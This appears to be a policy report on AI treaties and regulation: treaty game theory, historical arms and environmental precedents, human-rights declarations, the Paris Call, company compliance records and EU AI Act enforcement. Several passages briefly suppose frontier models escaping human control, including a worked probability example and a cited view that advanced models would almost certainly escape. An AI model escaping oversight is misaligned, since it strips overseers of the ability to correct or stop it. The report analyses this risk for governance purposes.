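All this changes if A's payoff from racing alone is 9 instead of 5. A then prefers to race even if it is certain B will hold back, because 9 is more than the 7 it would get if both held back. Reassurance no longer helps, since A's motive is now ambition as well as fear. The treaty would need a penalty for racing alone. A penalty of 4 would bring the payoff back to 5 and restore the original game. Verification would then also show when the penalty was due.

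Repetition could also help. Barrett shows that two states can always sustain cooperation if they interact repeatedly and care enough about the future. A state that raced alone would gain an extra 2 in the first round but lose far more if its rival raced from then on. This works only if there is a next round, and a government that expects the first country with a superintelligent system to gain permanent dominance has no reason to worry about later retaliation.

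The disagreement about AI treaties is partly about what the United States and China would gain by racing to build advanced AI. A state would gain little if an uncontrolled system would harm the winner as much as the loser, but a great deal if winning would bring lasting power at small risk. President Trump's talk of winning the AI race fits the second view, and verification alone would not persuade a government that holds it to join a treaty.

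### What happened to treaties that major states refused

The record of past treaties largely depends on whether a state outside could defeat the aim alone.

| Treaty | Members | Main states outside | Could one outsider defeat the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None | Soviet Union | Yes, by building a bomb |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 190 | India, Pakistan, Israel; North Korea since 2003 | Within its region |
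| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | All UN members | None now | Yes, if factories had moved there |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | About 190, but only 35 with targets in the first period | United States | Yes, by emitting more than the others saved |
| Mine-ban treaty, 1997 | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India | Only where it lays mines |
| International Criminal Court, 1998 | About 120 | United States, Russia, China, India | Only by shielding its own people and allies |

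In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, with inspections and with penalties that no state could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. On 30 December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the plan needed Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

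Each side feared being left exposed while the other kept or built the weapon. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear that the plan would preserve the American lead. Inspectors might have reduced the fear of cheating but could not have removed the conflict over who was ahead. China might similarly fear today that a limit on training runs would preserve an American lead.

The **Non-Proliferation Treaty** has worked better, although France and China stayed out until 1992 and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty only partly explains this, because American and Soviet security guarantees also gave allies a reason to do without the bomb. Holdouts did considerable damage in their own regions. India's 1974 test, for example, strengthened Pakistan's determination to build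 a weapon. But the holdouts did not cause the treaty to collapse elsewhere.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty benefited greatly from the support of both superpowers, which it allowed to keep their own weapons. The members' treatment of India is less encouraging. For years most nuclear suppliers refused to sell to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, they made an exception for India, which gained access to the trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. This suggests that a group of states may relax its penalties for a country that stays out when that country is a valuable partner.

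The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, notes that 35 countries accepted an average cut of 5% from 1990 levels for the first period. Most of them met their targets, some because their industry had collapsed with the Soviet bloc. But global carbon dioxide emissions were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990. American emissions were only part of the reason, since China and other fast-growing members had no targets. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* cites earlier researchers' judgment that Kyoto was "a largely ineffective treaty".

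Barrett pointed out in 1998 that the Kyoto Protocol had nothing to deter free-riders. Canada's withdrawal, announced in 2011, showed that this was a problem. Its emissions were far above its target, and by leaving it avoided the consequences of missing that target.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, has been very successful. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it in 1987 and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries stopped using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1995, and the rest of the world had stopped by 2010. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits the treaty with preventing millions of cases of skin cancer, cataracts and other illness.

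Members banned trade in the restricted substances with countries outside the treaty, so a factory that moved to a non-member to avoid the rules would have lost most of its customers. *Earth stewardship* attributes the treaty's success partly to this threat. A fund also paid developing countries to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals.

But ozone depletion was also an easier problem than most. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett argues that the benefits were so large that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. No government has a comparable incentive to act alone on frontier AI.

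The treaties that banned landmines and created the International Criminal Court show what members can achieve when no outsider can defeat the whole aim. Clearing a minefield in Cambodia, for example, saves lives whether or not Russia joins the ban. Parties to the mine-ban treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013.

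The benefit is less secure for a holdout's neighbours. Mine casualties have risen again, partly because of the war in Ukraine, where Russia has laid mines on a large scale. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. Evidently, members can accept a holdout for decades while it poses no direct threat to them, but can leave once it does.

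The International Criminal Court has convicted about ten people of war crimes or crimes against humanity since it opened in 2002, nearly all of them from African armed groups. It has issued warrants for Vladimir Putin of Russia and Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel, but it has no police and neither government will hand its leader over. Researchers disagree about how much the court deters atrocities.

The closest precedent for an AI treaty depends on the treaty's aim. A treaty to prevent anyone from building a dangerous frontier model would resemble the Baruch Plan, because one capable holdout could defeat it. If the United States and China agreed to keep such models from spreading to other countries, the treaty would look more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban on particular uses, such as AI systems that select human targets, might work like the mine ban, which benefits members even though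 some outsiders still use mines. The Montreal Protocol is the most attractive model, and a trade ban could similarly be applied through the few companies that make AI chips. But AI lacks the cheap substitutes that made it easy to give up CFCs.

### Ways to draw a holdout in

Trade measures could probably bring in most middle-sized countries, though not the United States. These measures would have to comply with trade law. Nordhaus thought a uniform tariff would conflict with existing rules, so he proposed amending them and banning retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) argues that a World Trade Organization panel would uphold a club that accepted any form of regulation that achieved the required result, though it concedes that the law is unsettled. An AI club could also invoke the national security exceptions in trade rules.

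Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest limits on chip production alongside export controls. The few governments that host the factories would apply these limits, so they could slow a holdout without its consent. But the limits would face the same difficulty as a chip embargo against the United States.

Shared benefits may be more useful than penalties at the start. The simulations in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* suggest that rewards work best while few states cooperate, and that penalties become useful once many do. Members must be able to withhold the rewards from outsiders, as they could with computing power. A lower risk of catastrophe would not work as a reward, because outsiders would benefit from it too.

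Governments may also quarrel over their shares of the gains. Nordhaus imagines three countries that divide a gain of 300 equally. Two of them could do better by agreeing to take 110 each and leave the third 80, but someone could then propose another deal, so no division is secure. Governments would also need something to offer the leading powers. China wants advanced chips, but other governments could give the United States little that it does not already have.

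In the two-state game, a clause that brings the treaty into force only after both states ratify it removes the risk that one state binds itself alone and receives a payoff of −5. Each can ratify without trusting the other to follow, though either could still cheat afterwards.

Such clauses help less in a large group. If a treaty among the ten states required all ten to ratify, and one refused, the other nine would be better off with a new treaty among themselves. The holdout knows this and can wait for them to make one. Barrett suspects that in most treaties these clauses help states to coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

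The Kyoto Protocol's condition for taking effect gave Russia a good deal of power. The treaty needed ratification by 55 states, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that hold a set share of computing power. On the UN Scientific Panel's figures for the largest known clusters, a required share above 25% would give the United States a veto, and one above 85% would give China a veto too.

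The most direct approach is to begin with an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a joint pause would gain much more time than a pause by one country, and the two could use that time to bring in others.

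A treaty between two states is easier to sustain than one among many, because each can respond directly if the other breaches it. But other countries might resent it, as many resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and China took 24 years to join that treaty, and there might be only a couple of years to bring holdouts into an AI treaty.

Until the United States and China agree, a treaty among other states could still be useful. Members could test models sold in their markets, share incident reports and register their own chips, which would make a later agreement quicker to set up. They would have good reason to be cautious about strict limits on their own developers, because they would bear the full burden of those limits while the largest training runs continued in the United States and China.

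## Human-rights declarations as a precedent for rules that are only partly observed

Governments that cannot bring the United States or China into a treaty can still publish rules and hope that some states and developers will follow them. Supporters of this approach often point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

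1. Governments all over the world violate the Universal Declaration.
2. It has nevertheless changed how some of them behave.
3. A declaration on AI would work in a similar way.
4. An AI declaration that powerful states ignore could therefore still be worth having.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The campaign group Amnesty International said in 2014 that it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. Researchers have argued about the second premise for more than two decades. The third gets much less attention, although the conclusion depends on it just as much.

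### The Universal Declaration and the covenants

Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, none voted against, and eight abstained. The abstainers were the Soviet Union and five other communist states, Saudi Arabia, and South Africa, whose government was then introducing apartheid. The 30 articles cover civil rights, such as freedom from torture, and social rights, such as education.

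The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a General Assembly resolution and created no legal duties. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission that drafted it, told the Assembly that it was not a treaty. Governments intended to negotiate binding rules afterwards, but took 18 years to agree on them. In 1966 the General Assembly adopted one covenant on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights, and both took effect in 1976. Each now has more than 170 parties. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second.

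### How a text can work without an enforcer

**National courts** can use a declaration as evidence of what the law is. In 1976 a Paraguayan police officer tortured 17-year-old Joelito Filártiga to death. His family later found the officer in New York and sued him there. In 1980 an American appeals court let the case proceed because torture violated customary international law, citing the Universal Declaration as part of its evidence. The family won about $10 million but never collected it. American judges have since become more cautious, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that the Declaration does not impose legal obligations by itself.

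Legislators borrow from human-rights declarations when they write laws. In *Getting to Rights* (2013), Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons compared the world's constitutions and found that international human-rights documents, starting with the Universal Declaration, had strongly influenced which rights the drafters included. This was true even in countries with no legal commitment to those documents, though a commitment increased the effect. A constitutional right can go unenforced, but citizens can invoke it in their own courts.

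**Domestic movements** can hold a government to commitments it has signed. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is perhaps a closer precedent for AI than the Universal Declaration, because rival great powers signed it and it was not a treaty. The Soviet Union accepted a passage on human rights in return for the Act's recognition of Europe's post-war borders. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report breaches of that passage. The authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, but similar groups formed elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, and their reports reached Western governments. Historians disagree about how much these groups contributed to the end of communist rule, since the Soviet economy was also failing.

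Other states can penalize a government that violates human rights. The UN imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, and the United States added economic sanctions in 1986. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s after decades of resistance inside the country, which the sanctions supported.

In all four routes, someone has to know about the violation and be free to act on it. The routes also take time. South Africa abstained in 1948 and did not hold its first election open to all races until 1994.

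### What researchers have measured

Most statistical studies examine human-rights treaties rather than the Universal Declaration. The Declaration applied to every country from the same day, so researchers cannot compare countries with and without it. Treaties are easier to study because some states ratify them years before others.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had no better record than expected without it, and some had a worse one. The results were more encouraging for full democracies. Hathaway suggested that governments get credit for ratifying because outsiders can see a ratification more easily than they can check what happens in prisons. A government may then ratify a treaty instead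 of reforming, which reduces the pressure on it to change.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied government repression in about 150 countries between 1976 and 1999. They found that ratifying human-rights treaties did not by itself reduce repression and was sometimes associated with more of it. But governments repressed less where citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. The paper calls this a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify treaties for show and activists then use the promise to put pressure on them.

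In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons explained who can use such promises, drawing on statistics for several major treaties and case studies of countries such as Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens of a stable democracy have less to gain from a treaty because they already have most of the rights in it, while citizens of a stable dictatorship have much to gain but cannot organise or win in court.

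Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that many earlier results came from a measurement error. Researchers usually score countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Over the decades, the people who write these reports have looked harder for abuses and counted more kinds of conduct as abuse. Suppose police in one country torture 1,000 people in 1980 and monitors discover 10% of cases, or 100. If the police torture 500 people in 2010 and monitors discover 40%, or 200, the reports show torture doubling even though it has halved.

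To correct for this, Fariss treated each country's respect for human rights as a hidden quantity and estimated it from several sources. He assumed that the standard for recording mass killings had stayed the same, because researchers keep revising those records as evidence emerges. He allowed the standard behind the annual reports to become stricter over time. On the corrected scores, respect for human rights had improved since around 1980, and states that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture had better records than states that had not. Earlier studies had found that ratifying states had worse records.

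Fariss's correction has its own weakness, because the improvement it shows came almost entirely from the decline in mass killings. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced his data on lesser abuses with random numbers and still got the same improvement. When they gave all the indicators equal weight, the improvement disappeared.

The broadest review, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), is less favourable to treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues collected 224 studies of treaties in many fields and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. For the others, including human-rights treaties, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties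 worked mainly by changing what governments considered normal, which a declaration might also do.

The findings conflict partly because of measurement and partly because states choose whether to ratify. A new democracy may ratify because it has already decided to reform, which makes the treaty look more effective than it was. The treaty can also look harmful if dictatorships ratify it to calm critics. Researchers try to compare states that were equally likely to ratify, but they can't observe a government's intentions. Averages also hide differences between countries. If a treaty helps in 30 countries and changes nothing in 130, a study of all 160 may find no clear effect.

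The second premise therefore seems true of some countries and some rights, but the effect is modest. That is a weak basis for optimism about frontier AI, which is developed mostly in the United States, a long-established democracy, and China, a secure one-party state. Simmons found little effect in either kind of country.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The families of torture victims usually know who did it, but a breach of an AI rule may have no victim for a long time. If a developer protects its model weights poorly or skips a safety test, perhaps a few dozen employees know, and nobody suffers until someone steals the weights or the model does harm. Even a person whom an AI system has already harmed may not realise it. If a bank's software rejects an applicant because of her postcode, she sees the refusal but not the reason for it.

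Human-rights rules also do good in proportion to how widely they are observed. If half of the world's torturers stop, many people escape torture even if the other half continue. Partial observance of AI rules would reduce some dangers in the same way, but it is unclear whether this holds for others.

| Danger | What partial observance achieves | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair automated decisions | Protects people wherever an organisation follows the rule | The people affected, if they know that software took part |
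| Mass surveillance | Protects people in countries that refrain from it | Journalists, dissidents and equipment suppliers |
| Fraud and fake images | Reduces the supply of tools, though criminals can switch to others | Victims and banks |
| Help with biological weapons | Little, if a determined user can turn to the least careful developer | Outside testers, if they have access to the model |
| Theft of model weights | Protects each careful developer, though a thief may need only one careless one | The developer's staff |
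| Loss of control over a frontier model | Depends on how dangerous each careless developer is | The developer's staff, and outsiders perhaps only after an incident |

Safety rules that only some developers follow can still reduce the risk of losing control of AI, even if a single careless developer could cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies build frontier models. A careless company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 0.5% chance, independently of the others. If all ten are careless, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If five of them become careful, it falls to about 25%, and if all ten do, it falls to about 5%. In this example, partial observance achieves nearly half of the risk reduction that full observance would.

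The result changes if each careless company has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe. With ten careless companies it is almost certain, and if five of them become careful, the chance is still 97%. Someone who thinks that any sufficiently advanced model would almost certainly escape control, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, has good reason to expect little from a declaration that only some companies follow, but someone who thinks each careless project adds a small risk should value every company that improves. A promise from a developer two years behind the frontier also removes less danger than one from a leader.

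AI is a harder case than human rights in two other respects. A government that stops torturing prisoners next year limits the damage, but a developer that has published dangerous model weights cannot recall the copies. The United States, the most powerful country at the time, also supported the Universal Declaration and helped to write it, whereas today's American government opposes global AI rules.

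A few companies do most frontier AI work, and unlike a dictator's police force, they depend on customers, investors and scarce researchers who can leave. A declaration that gave researchers and large customers a clear standard to insist on might therefore influence a company faster than human-rights texts have influenced governments.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. All 193 of its members at the time supported it, which makes it the nearest AI equivalent of the Universal Declaration. They agreed, among other things, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. The Recommendation is not binding, but members must report periodically on how they apply it.

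China was among the UNESCO members that agreed to the Recommendation in 2021, and its police still use AI for very large-scale surveillance. The United States was not a member then, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The Recommendation has probably mattered more in countries with no AI policy of their own. UNESCO offers them a method for assessing their laws and institutions, and dozens of governments have used it. An assessment can lead to a better law, but completing one doesn't show that the law has improved.

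Most of the Recommendation concerns uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs or welfare, where rules help even if they are only partly observed. The members set no limits on training runs and no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone further and produced a treaty. It adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. According to Council of Europe guidance, states that join must ensure that AI use respects principles such as equality, privacy and accountability. People must be told when they are dealing with a machine, get enough information to challenge a decision, and have somewhere to complain. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems to human rights and democracy, and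 be able to ban particular uses.

These duties would partly solve the problem of invisible breaches. The bank's applicant, for example, could find out that software had assessed her and then contest the result.

The treaty's exemptions are broad. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a very large model without releasing it would therefore mostly fall outside the treaty, even though it is the activity a global regulator would most want to supervise.

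States also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the duties directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) considers the treaty's flexible principles a strength but expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit its effect. Israel has signed the treaty, but Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, pointed out that it would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

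By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so all three still have to come from states such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments show where they stand. Signing brings good publicity at once, whereas ratification takes more work. Jimoh suspects that some governments are also wary of the Conference of the Parties, which members will form once the convention takes effect. The conference will examine how each member applies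 the convention and may gradually build up common expectations. It could not punish anyone, so if governments are hesitating because of it, they must think that review by other states can influence them.

This resembles Hathaway's account of human-rights treaties, except that here most governments have received credit for signing without even ratifying. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* argues that if a group of mostly democratic states needed such wide exemptions, a worldwide negotiation at the UN might produce no binding treaty, or one like the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

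### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 deals with frontier models directly. About 50 participants met in Paris or joined by video, including government and AI company leaders, researchers and civil society representatives, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French presidency calls the declaration the first to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the main novelty may be that they and governments signed the same text.

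The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

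The signatories' main promises are these:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- Developers will disclose capabilities and limitations as well as known risks, and will be able to shut down models under their control even during training and internal use.
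- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.
- All of them will improve the sharing of information about serious incidents, and will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

The promise about shutdown goes further than most AI texts because it covers unreleased models. The whistleblower channels are also useful, since staff are often the only people who can see a breach. But employees of OpenAI or Anthropic work mostly in the United States, and the American government has not promised them anything under this text.

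Other promises give signatories a lot of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with their existing arrangements. A company that lets evaluators in for a week before a release could say that it already complies. Signatories also commit to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

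The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, said that the Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reports. The text supports that criticism. The signatories agreed on no deadlines or penalties, and they set no shared limit on acceptable risk, so no test result would oblige a company to stop. The Universal Declaration had none of these either, but most of its articles are clear enough for a victim to say that a government has broken them. No one can say that a company has broken a promise to do what is "appropriate" until they settle what that word means.

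### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

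The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This is one of the areas where a single failure can matter most. The score probably exaggerates the problem, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the 11 also don't develop large models, so the commitment didn't suit them well.

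A high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without promising to. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, but they may have both joined the forum and kept the commitments because they already took safety seriously. Scholars of human-rights treaties face the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they have done to meet each commitment, so that outsiders could at least see what changed after the companies signed.

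The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had stricter terms. Twenty companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that about a year and a half later, eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories it names: MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

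Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check, but the quality of the published frameworks was low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates 12 of them against risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were so vague that nobody could tell whether the company had kept them. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but most companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%.

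Cohere, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Paris Call. Their earlier record suggests that they will keep promises that require little of them and that outsiders can easily check. The public repository of evaluation results could make more promises easy to check, because customers and journalists would see which developers had contributed nothing. The signatories have not said who will run the repository or when it will open. They also have no regulator to complain to if a company does not take part, unlike those who rely on the EU's code of practice, which is backed by law.

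## How EU law reaches AI companies based elsewhere

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, so the term covers every frontier model on sale today. The EU did not need American or Chinese consent for these rules, because it is regulating its own market.

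The rules may also change what companies do outside Europe. If a developer prefers to follow one standard worldwide, customers in Brazil or Japan get safeguards that their own governments never required. Anu Bradford, a law professor, called this influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The effect is de facto when companies apply the rules elsewhere and de jure when other governments write similar laws.

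### Which companies and models the Act covers

Under Article 2, the AI Act binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU and those that give their models away. Providers from outside must also appoint a representative in Europe for officials to deal with, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024). The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

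All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act calls these models "with systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities create a risk of large-scale harm.

Article 51 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about nine days. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives the provider two weeks to notify the AI Office after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, so the Office can hear about a large run before it starts. The Act does not require the provider to get permission for such a run, which the MIRI draft treaty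 would forbid.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with computation below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). A model like DeepSeek-R1 would need this designation, because its estimated training computation is below the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold too, so the EU does not need to pass a new law each time algorithms improve.

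### Duties and the code of practice

*Article 55* of the Act sets out what the provider of a systemic-risk model has to do:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, sale or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
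- It must protect the model adequately against theft and cyberattack.

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which tests are good enough.

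A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, explains how developers can meet the duties. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who drafted it. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

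A company that refuses to sign the code still has every duty in Article 55 and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. A signatory can point to the code instead, and the Commission must take the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks are not enough, it can demand information or access to a model for its own evaluation, and order the provider to reduce a risk.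 It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* allows this for a deliberate or negligent breach of the rules. The same maximum applies if a provider answers a request for information falsely or not at all, refuses to give access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

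Turnover here means the whole corporate group's turnover (Freshfields, a law firm, in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*). For Google, this would be the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was $350 billion in 2024. Three per cent of that is $10.5 billion.

These powers go well beyond those of the American and British AI institutes, but they do not let the Commission send inspectors into a data centre in Texas to count chips.

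### Whether companies would follow the rules outside Europe

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) was the first full attempt to apply Bradford's theory to AI. It describes two decisions that a company makes when the EU adopts a stricter rule. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a separate version for Europe. A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant product everywhere.

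Some companies have extended the protections of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, to users outside Europe, and others have not. Microsoft gave customers worldwide the law's main rights, while Facebook changed its terms so that the law would not cover about 1.5 billion users outside Europe.

Bradford names five conditions that favour selling a single version of a product in all regions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, targets of regulation that cannot move away, and products that are costly to vary by region.

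**Market size.** The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU and the United States together account for more than half of world spending on AI. The few companies that sell frontier models also operate internationally, which gives them a reason to care about EU rules that a company selling only at home would not have. The market-size condition holds for American developers, but less clearly for Chinese ones with small European sales.

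**Regulatory capacity.** This is the condition that the EU meets least well, although Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU highly on it, mainly for its record of writing workable laws. Supervising frontier models takes scarcer skills than writing laws. In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A panel of 60 independent scientists and a group of specialised safety firms will help.

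EU rules can change conduct elsewhere only if they are stricter than other rules. On frontier safety they are, at least compared with American federal policy, which relies on voluntary agreements. But the EU duties are mostly procedural, so a developer that already tests its models and guards their weights carefully may have to change little beyond its paperwork.

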